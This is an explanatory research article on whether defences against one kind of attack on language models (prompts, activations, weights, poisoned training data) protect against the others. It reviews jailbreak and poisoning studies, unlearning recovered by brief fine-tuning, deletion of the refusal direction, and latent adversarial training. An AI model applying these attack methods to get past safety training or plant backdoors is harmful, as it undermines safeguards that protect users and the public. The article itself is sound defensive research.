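# Does robustness transfer between input, activation, weight and training-data attacks?

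## The four attack surfaces and what transfer means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for each one. A stack of layers then transforms those numbers, and the intermediate values are the model's activations. The model's weights are the stored numbers, usually billions of them, that govern every step. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

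A developer sets the weights by training the model on a vast body of text, adjusting them a little at a time to improve its predictions. A second, much smaller round of training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. So the training data shape the weights, the weights turn an input into activations, and the activations produce the output.

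An attacker can interfere with a model through four attack surfaces: its inputs, activations, weights and training data. The attacker may want to get an answer the model would normally refuse, recover dangerous knowledge the developer tried to remove, or plant new behaviour. Defences exist for all four surfaces, but researchers mostly design and test each defence against attacks on one of them. Whether the protection extends to the other three is an empirical question that needs to be stated carefully.

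### Who can reach each surface

An input attack changes only the text or other input that goes into the model. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Any customer who can send requests to a hosted model through its API can try one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this capability query access. It separately lists attackers who edit a web page or document that the model will later read for someone else. These attackers never send the model a request, but this is still an input attack because they change only the text the model reads.

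In an activation attack, the attacker alters the model's internal numbers while it runs, for instance by adding a chosen vector to the output of one layer. Changing embeddings directly also counts, because the attacker can use values that no text would produce, whereas typed text can only select embeddings from a fixed list. Someone who has downloaded the weights can carry out these attacks because they run the model on their own machine, but an API customer can only send ordinary input and receive output.

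A weight attack changes the model's parameters. The attacker may train the model further on chosen data (fine-tuning), zero out some of the weights (pruning) or edit them directly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) group activation and weight attacks together as "model tampering" in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They see the risk in models whose weights are public or might leak, and in models that a company lets its customers fine-tune.

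Access to these three surfaces is nested. Someone who holds the weights can attack all three and can sometimes achieve the same effect through more than one of them. An ordinary API customer can attack only the input.

An attacker who targets training data needs no access to the model, only to something that a developer will train on. Developers scrape text from so many public sources that anyone who publishes on the web has some chance of contributing. The usual goal is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control some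 percentage of the data. If a fixed count is enough, using a bigger dataset doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison.

### Fine-tuning attacks and poisoned data

Fine-tuning attacks and training-data attacks both change a model's weights by training it on bad data, but they differ in how much the attacker controls. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model, chooses all of the new data, decides how long to train, and can try again if the result disappoints. In a training-data attack, or poisoning, somebody else trains the model, and the attacker's material is a small part of a mostly clean dataset. The stage of training doesn't distinguish the two, because fine-tuning data can also be poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this and found that the number of poisoned samples needed again stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew.

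The difference in control determines which defences are possible. A developer who fears poisoning can filter the data before training, inspect the model afterwards and retrain it if necessary. But one who fears that others will fine-tune a downloaded model has to build all the protection into the weights before releasing them.

Commercial fine-tuning services fall between the two. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs and chooses some training settings. The company runs classifiers over the data, rejects datasets with too much harmful content, and does the training itself. A malicious customer therefore supplies all of the fine-tuning data but has no direct access to the weights. Vassilev and colleagues group this case with downloaded weights under "model control",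 which seems the better category because the customer picks the whole dataset and wants the altered model for their own use. But someone with downloaded weights doesn't face the company's screening, so a failed attack on a service is weak evidence about how the same model would hold up if its weights were available to download.

The border case is also becoming less common, at least at one large provider. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and active customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft still allows fine-tuning of some older models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its Foundry blog, says current customers can continue training those two.

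### How researchers score an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted output. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and who judges the output. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies count a request as a success if the attack works in any one of several responses. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The same attack can therefore score 1% with one try per request and about 60% with 90.

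The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without stock refusal phrases as a success, but 2.7% when a second model checked whether the response gave specific and convincing help. Many of the supposed successes were just the request translated back into English.

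That second standard comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but contains nothing useful.

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), is the standard test of whether a model has dangerous knowledge, as opposed to whether it is willing to share it. Its questions cover material close to hazardous biology and have four choices each, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it could help build a weapon. Middling scores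 are harder to interpret because, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

Finally, utility tests measure how well a model does ordinary tasks. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams across many subjects. MT-Bench grades longer written answers, so it also shows whether the model still writes fluently.

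### Transfer of robustness

Suppose that a developer hardens a model against jailbreaks and somebody then fine-tunes it. The defence transfers to the weight surface if fine-tuning now succeeds less often than it did on the same model without the defence. In symbols, for a surface *s* that the defence was not built for:

transfer(*s*) = success rate on the undefended model − success rate on the defended model

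The attack success rates on the hardened and undefended models must come from the same attack, with the same budget and the same judge. The undefended model's rate is the easiest to leave out, but the hardened model's rate means little without it. A 50% success rate on a hardened model is an improvement if the rate was 80% before hardening, but not if it was already 50%.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare a model with two hardened versions of it. Attacks on the original model succeed 80% of the time on every surface. In the bottom row, the attacker has planted a backdoor through the training data, and the attack succeeds if the trigger still works after hardening.

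| Surface attacked | Undefended original | Model A, built to resist jailbreaks | Model B, built to resist fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 80% | 10% (the defence's own surface) | 90%: negative transfer |
| Activations | 80% | 10%: full transfer | 80%: no transfer |
| Weights | 80% | 50%: partial transfer | 20% (the defence's own surface) |
| Training data | 80% | 80%: no transfer | 60%: partial transfer |

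Model A's defence cuts jailbreaks by 70 points. It cuts activation attacks by the same amount, which is full transfer, and weight attacks by 30 points, or about 43% of the reduction in jailbreaks. It has no effect on the backdoor. Model B's owner has made the model harder to fine-tune but easier to jailbreak. Testing only weight attacks would show a clear improvement and miss the increased vulnerability to jailbreaks.

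Robustness can fail to transfer even between attacks on the same surface. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score texts, such as those that rank search results, and reports that defences against small changes of wording do not reliably protect against inserted content, or vice versa. For one class of these models, training against inserted content was sometimes associated with lower robustness to other manipulations. A claim that a model is robust to input attacks therefore applies only to the attacks that were tested.

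### Prediction is a different claim

Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 65 models, all derived from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. Models that were more vulnerable to several kinds of tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. An evaluator can therefore run a tampering attack that takes little compute and estimate how a model would fare against prompts that nobody has written yet. But this result concerns how models rank, so it does not show that a defence against one attack makes the other less successful.

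In a second invented example, an undefended model falls to 80% of jailbreaks and 80% of fine-tuning attacks. Three hardened versions fall to 10%, 20% and 30% of jailbreaks, and to 80%, 85% and 90% of fine-tuning attacks. The two rates are perfectly correlated across the hardened versions, but robustness hasn't transferred, because all three are far safer than the original against jailbreaks and none is safer against fine-tuning. Transfer can also occur without correlation. If a defence brought every model down to the same low rate on both surfaces, transfer would be large, but the rates wouldn't vary between models and so couldn't be correlated.

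### Broken models look robust

If a defence leaves a model unable to write a coherent sentence, the model will pass nearly every safety test on every surface because it cannot help with any request. A careless reader would mistake this for excellent transfer.

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. In Che and colleagues' tests, the strongest tampering attack raised the TAR model's WMDP-Bio score to only 36%, while every other method they tried ended at 57% or higher. But the TAR model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.78 for the original model. To account for this damage, Che and colleagues subtract the loss of utility from the loss of hazardous knowledge, then divide by the largest possible knowledge loss, which is a fall to the accuracy of random guessing. TAR lowered the WMDP-Bio score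 by 0.42 and average utility by about 0.38, and the largest possible knowledge loss was 0.45, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09. The best method scored 0.96.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a released TAR model in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of tampering attacks. The model's worst StrongREJECT score after attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The TAR model may have some real resistance to tampering, but the damage to its capabilities makes it impossible to tell how much.

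Attacks can also make a model less capable. Souly, Lu and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse. Fine-tuning can do far more damage. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of one model without limiting side effects, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. A fair test of transfer needs to measure how both the defence and the attack affect the model's utility.

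### Suppression and removal

A defence that leaves utility intact may work by suppression, where the model still has a capability but the defence hides it, or by removal, where the model does not have the capability at all. This distinction gives the best first guess about whether robustness will transfer. Suppression blocks particular routes to a capability, so an attacker using another surface may still reach it. Removal should hold on every surface unless the attacker restores the capability.

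*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows suppression in a very small network. After training silenced one output, a useful signal for that output could remain just below its activation threshold, and restoring a single parameter partly exposed the signal. The paper does not establish that large language models behave the same way.

Evidence from large models points in that direction, though. Li and colleagues hoped that unlearning, which is training a model to lose specific knowledge, would leave nothing for a jailbreak to find. They reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple probes of the activations recovered what their method had removed. Che and colleagues then fine-tuned models from eight unlearning methods, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. This restored more than 30 percentage points on WMDP-Bio for every method that had preserved utility. For six of the eight methods,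 a single step restored over 25 points. The knowledge was probably still in the models. Fine-tuning on biology papers could in principle teach it afresh, but one step is very little training.

In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) put a middle level between suppressing the behaviour and true forgetting, in which the defence weakens the model's internal representation of the knowledge without erasing it. They tie the levels to the attacker's access. Suppression can be enough against casual users who only send prompts. They say hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, meaning the model ends up equivalent to one that never saw the data, but none of the methods they reviewed achieves this.

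The direct way to get such a model is to leave the material out of training from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did with hazardous biology. An attacker can still supply the missing material in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about it when the input included the passage with the answer.

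## When a change on one surface can be reproduced on another

A passage in the prompt could supply the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out of their models' training data, and further training on the same passage might have done so too. When changes on two surfaces can produce the same result, a defence on one may also protect the other. If every prompt had the same effect as some change to the activations, a model that withstood every change to its activations would also withstand every prompt. Algebra shows which changes can be reproduced exactly on another surface and which can be reproduced only for a single input.

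### Activation shifts and weight edits

Most of the arithmetic inside a language model consists of multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a grid of weights). If the vector is *x* and the matrix is *W*, the output is *Wx*. An activation attack that adds a vector *d* changes the output to *Wx* + *d*. A weight attack that adds a matrix *E* to *W* changes it to *Wx* + *Ex*. The two agree if *Ex* = *d*, and one matrix with that property is

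*E* = *d x*ᵀ / |*x*|²

Here *d x*ᵀ is the grid of products of each entry of *d* with each entry of *x*, and |*x*|² is the sum of the squares of *x*'s entries. Multiplying *E* by *x* produces another |*x*|², which cancels the denominator and leaves *d*. *E* is a rank-one matrix because every row is a multiple of the same vector.

For example, let *W* be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let *x* = (1, 2) and *d* = (0.5, 0). Then |*x*|² = 5 and the edit is [[0.1, 0.2], [0, 0]]. The table compares this edit with the activation shift on three inputs.

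| Input | Output after the activation shift | Output after the weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| (4, 8) | (4.5, 8) | (6, 8) |
| (2, −1) | (2.5, −1) | (2, −1) |

The activation shift always adds 0.5. The weight edit adds 0.5 for the first input, 2 for the second, which is four times as long, and nothing for the third, which is at right angles to *x*. So a weight edit can match an activation shift exactly on one input but not on others. Matching it on one input is enough for an attacker who cares about a single prompt, but one who wants the model to comply with every harmful request needs an edit that works across many inputs.

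A weight edit can reproduce two kinds of activation change on every input. The first is steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. Many layers compute *Wx* + *b*, where *b* is a stored vector called the bias, so adding *d* to the bias shifts every output by *d*. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering is therefore equivalent to changing a bias. The second is deleting a direction, which means subtracting the part of each activation that points that way. This operation is linear, so an attacker can make it permanent by building it into the matrix that produces the activation. Attackers do this to the refusal direction, along which many models represent the decision to refuse, but whether it succeeds against a hardened model has to be tested experimentally.

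In the opposite direction, any weight edit *E* in a single layer shifts the activations by *Ex*, where *x* is the layer's input. A fixed vector cannot reproduce this shift because it changes with the input, but an attacker who computes a new shift for each input can reproduce it exactly.

For whole models, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning all the weights with training small add-ons that adjust the output of each block of layers. The add-ons had 0.04% as many parameters as the model, and on average their accuracy was within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. But one method cannot always reproduce the other's effect. Suppose a block outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* replaces negative numbers with zero. Fine-tuning the weights after *F* can produce *x* + *aF*(*x*) for any *a*, while rescaling the block's output gives *b*(*x* + *F*(*x*))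 for any *b*. When *x* is negative, *F*(*x*) is zero, so this kind of fine-tuning leaves the output at *x*, whereas rescaling changes it to *bx*. Rescaling therefore cannot change the output for positive inputs without also changing it for negative ones, as fine-tuning can.

An attacker who changes both weights and activations can set each change independently. Adila and colleagues trained the two together, forcing them to learn different things, and performance rose by up to 3.8% over training either alone. Their tasks were unrelated to safety, but the result suggests that testing each surface separately could miss attacks that combine them.

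### What training data can do to the weights

Each step of training reduces an error. For a single layer that should turn *x* into a target *y*, a common measure of error is ½|*Wx* − *y*|². Its gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, is (*Wx* − *y*)*x*ᵀ. A training step moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

change in *W* = η (*y* − *Wx*) *x*ᵀ

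This has the same rank-one form as before. In the earlier example, training on the target (1.5, 2) with a learning rate of 0.2 produces exactly the edit [[0.1, 0.2], [0, 0]]. In a network with many layers, the error term for each matrix comes from the layers after it, but each step is still built from errors multiplied by inputs.

An attacker who poisons training data controls only a few of the training steps. Someone with direct access to the model's weights could write in any weights that poisoned training produces, but poisoning can't reproduce every direct edit because it can reach only weights that training can reach. For example, if a single linear layer learns by plain gradient steps, every row of the total change to its weight matrix is a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are all multiples of (1, 2), training will never alter the layer's response to (2, −1),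 however many such examples the attacker adds, while a direct edit can.

The same algebra suggests why clean data may not undo a backdoor. If the trigger produces an input orthogonal to every input in the clean data, training on clean data does not change the layer's response to it. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on the amount of clean text, although a single linear layer is much simpler than a language model.

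### Prompts as temporary weight updates

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its stored weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) shows that the prompt has the same effect on the output as a weight edit.

Language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, in which each block has two main parts. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention layer's output for a token *x* on its own, *A*(*C*, *x*) its output when a context *C* comes first, and δ the difference between them. The MLP begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix *W*. Deleting the context and making the following edit gives the MLP exactly the same result to work with:

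change in *W* = (*W*δ) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / |*A*(*x*)|²

This is the formula for matching an activation shift, with *W*δ as the shift and *A*(*x*) as the input. Dherin and colleagues prove that it gives the smallest edit that matches the MLP's first step, measured by the square root of the sum of the edit's squared entries. The edit also does not change the response to any input at right angles to *A*(*x*).

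The result holds only if *A*(*x*) is not zero. In blocks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it back, the match also requires changing a bias. The edit depends on the token *x*, so each new token needs a new edit. These edits describe a different calculation that would have given the same answer, and the model does not compute them when it runs.

Later work extended the result to more realistic models. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, covered every token position, later blocks and the normalisation layers that keep activations within a stable range. Newer models such as Gemma and Llama lack the biases that the original proof relied on, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, derived edits to other parameters.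 They tested the edits on a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by removing the prompt and recomputing the edits for every token. At standard numerical precision, the edited model chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. At the lower precision common in practice, the simplest version of the edits matched 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version matched all tokens.

A jailbreak is thus equivalent to a series of weight edits, one set for each token. A fine-tuning attacker must use one set of weights for all tokens, so training a defence against such attacks does not expose it to edits that change from token to token. However, a single edit can approximate the series. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to a sample of queries in a one-layer transformer that solved regression problems, and the edited model's predictions for new queries improved as the sample grew to 100. *Transmuting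 prompts into weights* (2025) also merges the separate edits into a single matrix, built from a sum of rank-one updates. The more closely a single edit reproduces a prompt's effect, the more reason there is to expect a defence against weight attacks to help against that prompt.

### The containment argument

These equivalences suggest a simple argument for transfer. Every prompt selects a list of embeddings, and embeddings count as activations, so a model that behaves safely under every activation change also behaves safely under every prompt. Likewise, poisoned data act by changing the weights, so a model that behaves safely under every weight change also behaves safely after training on poisoned data.

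The argument is valid, but no defence can meet its premise that the model is safe under every possible activation change, because an attacker who overwrites the last layer's activations can choose the output directly. A defender therefore has to limit the size of the changes the defence covers, and this limit is often called a budget. A jailbreak that replaces a whole prompt may move the activations much further than the budget allows, in which case the defence was never trained against changes that large.

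Budgets on different surfaces are also hard to compare because the conversion between them can depend on the input. The smallest weight edit that reproduces a shift *d* on an input *x* has size |*d*|/|*x*|. A shift of size 0.5 therefore needs an edit of about 0.22 when the input is (1, 2), but only about 0.056 when it is (4, 8).

The units of a weight budget are arbitrary too. In a network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. But an edit of fixed size to the second layer now has ten times the effect. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points this out and limits changes to each layer's weights to a fraction of their size, while using a fixed limit for changes to the input. This solves the problem of scale within the weights, but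 does not establish which weight budget corresponds to a given input budget.

Damage to the model may be a better common measure. Xu and colleagues increased the strength of weight edits and steering vectors in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. For both methods, the effect on the model's preferences at first grew roughly linearly and then levelled off, while its ability to write a coherent answer to the request was highest near zero strength and gradually fell. An evaluator could therefore compare attacks on the two surfaces at the same loss of utility. This would be fairer, but it would not provide the guarantee that the containment argument also needs.

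Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. It repeatedly searches for a damaging change and trains the model to behave correctly under it, but the search can miss worse changes within the budget. Measured success rates give even less assurance. If a model withstands 95% of the activation changes in a test, the changes that harmful prompts produce could all be among the remaining 5%.

Some researchers have tried to prove a link between surfaces instead. One recent certificate used the curvature of a model's error under weight changes to infer how much input change the model could withstand. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the certificate fails by a factor of more than 210. The certificate left out the slope of the error on individual examples, which can remain even when training has brought the slope of the average error to zero. The paper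 derives a valid replacement, but the new bound is on changes to the model's internal features, so it does not show that a model robust to weight changes is also robust to input changes.

The argument also fails for poisoned data because of timing. A defence against fine-tuning is meant to resist changes made to the hardened model, but a backdoor may already be in the weights when hardening begins. The defence would then have to remove the backdoor, which is a different task from resisting new changes.

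### Attacking inputs and weights together

In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested transfer between inputs and weights in small image classifiers. They first worked out how far an attacker could move a network's output by changing its inputs and weights at the same time.

Their worked case is a network with four weight matrices, *W*₁ to *W*₄, and a function such as ReLU between them. The attacker may change each entry of the input by at most εₓ and each entry of *W*₂ by at most ε₂. What matters for the classification is the margin, the lead of one class's score over another's. The attack can shift the margin by at most

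(ε₂ ‖*z*₁‖ + εₓ ‖*Ŵ*₂‖ ‖*W*₁‖) × ‖*W*₃‖ × *D*

The size of a matrix, such as ‖*W*₁‖, is here the largest total of absolute values in any of its rows. It is the most by which that matrix can magnify a change when the attacker limits each entry separately. The parts of the bound are:

- ε₂ ‖*z*₁‖ is the error from the changed weights. The vector *z*₁ is the first layer's output and ‖*z*₁‖ the sum of its absolute values. Each changed weight multiplies one entry of *z*₁, so the errors cannot add up to more than this.
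- εₓ ‖*Ŵ*₂‖ ‖*W*₁‖ is the error from the changed input after the first two layers have magnified it. *Ŵ*₂ is the second matrix as the attacker has left it, so changing the weights can also make the input change more damaging.
- ‖*W*₃‖ is the most by which the third layer can magnify the two errors together.
- *D* is the total absolute difference between the rows of *W*₄ that score the two classes. An error that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the margin.

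As an illustration, suppose ε₂ = 0.01 and ‖*z*₁‖ = 20, so the weight error is 0.2. If εₓ = 0.1 and the first two matrices have sizes 3 and 2, the input error is 0.6. The total error is then 0.8, which a third layer of size 2 and a *D* of 1.5 multiply to 2.4. If the correct class leads by more than 2.4, no attack within these limits can change the prediction. If it leads by less, an attack may still not exist, because the bound uses the worst case at every layer.

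Both errors pass through the third and fourth layers, so a defence that makes those layers less sensitive should help against both attacks. However, multiplying *W*₁ by ten and dividing *W*₂ by ten makes ‖*z*₁‖, and hence the weight error, ten times larger without changing the network's outputs or its sensitivity to input changes. Two networks can therefore be equally robust to input changes but differ greatly in how much a fixed change to their weights harms them.

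Tsai and colleagues trained six four-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. One had standard training, one had adversarial training against input changes, one had training against weight changes, and three had training against both. They then attacked the networks by altering inputs and weights together, with many combinations of limits.

The network trained against input changes was less robust to weight changes than the standard one. The network trained against weight changes was only slightly more robust to input changes than the standard one, even though, according to the listed settings, its training also penalized sensitivity to small input changes, which should have helped. The three networks trained against both did much better overall. The best of them combined adversarial training on inputs with a penalty taken from the weight part of the bound, and its accuracy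 across the whole range of attacks was about 24% higher than that of adversarial training alone.

These networks are very small, and the attacks only had to make them misread a digit. Someone who fine-tunes a language model can change the weights as much as they like, as long as the model still writes useful answers. The experiment shows that robustness to input changes can come with greater vulnerability to weight changes, but not how often this happens in larger models.

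### Perturbing weights during adversarial training

Training against weight changes is awkward because the defender and attacker adjust the same weights. In a companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising a bound on the damage such changes can do instead of simulating an attack.

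*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* does simulate one, although its purpose is to make image classifiers more robust to changed inputs. At each training step, the method finds altered images that the network gets wrong, then nudges all the weights in the direction that makes its errors on those images worse. It computes the next update from that damaged position and then takes the nudge away. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that achieve

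min over *w*, max over *v*, of the average over images of [max over *x*′ of the loss at weights *w* + *v* on the altered image *x*′]

where *v* is the nudge. The network has to perform well across a whole neighbourhood of weights, which makes it harder to fit the quirks of particular training images.

Such overfitting is a serious problem in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary adversarially trained network correctly classified 84% of its training images under attack but only 43% of new ones. Nudging the weights raised the best accuracy under attack on new images reached during training from 52.79% to 55.39%. It raised the accuracy at the end of training, when overfitting is worst, from 44.44% to 54.73%.

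Perturbing weights during training can improve robustness to input attacks, but this isn't transfer in the strict sense because the same training also attacks the inputs. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists several later versions of the method, including ones that perturb only the most sensitive layers or adapt the size of the perturbation to each layer.

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the nudge to find the source of the gain. Small nudges improved robustness to input attacks, but large ones reduced it, apparently because the network had to use capacity to resist weight changes. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "not mutually beneficial" and that the method works mainly by preventing overfitting. They then nudged the weights only on altered images that the network already classified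 with a small error. With this change, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 58.55%, compared with 55.54% for the original method and 52.32% with no nudges. If robustness to weight changes itself protected against input attacks, using fewer nudges should have reduced the benefit.

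## Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) allows a cleaner test of transfer than the weight-perturbation experiments did. It perturbs only the model's activations, or latent states, and researchers then test the finished model against prompts, backdoor triggers or fine-tuning. The containment argument gives some reason to hope that robustness will transfer, because every prompt affects a model through its activations.

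### How latent adversarial training works

LAT splits the model at one of its layers. The early part, *f*, turns an input *x* into activations *f*(*x*), and the later part, *g*, turns those activations into an output. Each training step has two stages:

1. The training program searches for a vector δ which, on top of *f*(*x*), makes the model behave as badly as possible. It follows the gradient of the error for several steps and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds a limit ε.
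2. The program adjusts the weights so that the output is right even with δ in place, then discards δ.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

min over θ of the sum over examples of [max over δ of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)], with |δ| ≤ ε

where θ stands for all the weights and *y* for the right output.

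Suppose a toy model computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* from its activations *h* and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Let *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −6, and let a harmful request produce *h* = (2, 1). Then *w*·*h* is 10, the score is 4 and the model refuses 98% of the time. The most damaging δ points opposite to *w* and lowers the score by 5ε, since *w* has length 5. With ε = 0.5 the refusal rate falls to 82%, and with ε = 1 it falls to 27%. LAT could counter this by changing *f* so that harmful requests produce activations further along *w*. If *w*·*h* rises to 13, the score is 7, and the most damaging δ of length 1 still leaves a refusal rate of 88%.

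But *w* is also this model's refusal direction, and an attacker can delete it. Deletion removes all of *w*·*h*, however large training has made it, so the score drops to −6 and the refusal rate to 0.2%, with or without LAT. In the trained model, deletion moves the activations by 2.6, far more than the maximum of 1 covered in training.

Casper and colleagues' version is untargeted, which means that any failure will do, so δ may simply turn the output into gibberish. Targeted LAT looks for a δ that produces a particular bad output ỹ, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) puts both sides into one formula:

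min over θ, max over δ, of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) − loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), ỹ), with δ again limited in length

With *y* as the refusal, the attack makes refusing less likely and complying more likely, and the weight update does the reverse.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most influential tests of the targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. For jailbreaks, they replace the subtracted loss with −log(1 − *P*(ỹ)), where *P*(ỹ) is the probability of the harmful answer. Subtracting the loss would reward the model without limit for making that answer less likely, whereas the new term falls to zero as the probability does. They usually perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit on perturbation size, and only at the prompt's tokens. A further term, computed without perturbations, preserves the model's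 behaviour on harmless requests.

### Why it might transfer to other surfaces

Many different prompts can lead a model to much the same internal state. One jailbreak may use role-play and another a string of nonsense, but if both work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, a single change to the activations can imitate both. A defender who trains against that change doesn't have to find the prompts. Casper and colleagues add that a model's inner layers represent concepts more compactly and abstractly than text does, so searching there may reveal failures that are hard to find by varying the input. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting LAT to produce more persistent changes than input-level training.

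LAT's attacks also cover activations that no prompt could produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage against failures the developer has not foreseen. They say they are not trying to stop an attacker who can change activations.

Their experiments gave mixed support. In an image classifier, they compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs, using 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack 68% more than adversarial training did. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was only 1.1%. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure. The results depended on which layer they perturbed, and they had no principled way to choose ε.

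### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three forms: as Meta released it, after further refusal training, and after refusal training combined with perturbations of the embeddings and four inner layers. The refusal training made refusals of harmful requests more likely and harmful answers less likely. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for the two further-trained forms.

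| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR: another model keeps rewriting the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling: the attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt: automated search for adversarial tokens | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG: another automated token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
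| Many example exchanges, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the average. The perturbations lowered the average further, from 6.0% to 1.8%, and helped most against PAIR, to which refusal training had made the model more vulnerable. They also reduced MMLU accuracy slightly, from 63.9% after refusal training to 61.3%.

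The table doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding perturbations, because the third model had both. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested refusal training with embedding perturbations but no LAT on the older Llama-2-7B-chat, and no attack succeeded more than 4.3% of the time. Adding LAT gave the best average, but there was little left to improve.

The size of the measured gain also depends on the judge. With a different automated judge, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the defences compared similarly. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against most of the attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG. The researchers still found prompts that worked against the hardened Llama-3 model when they probed it by hand.

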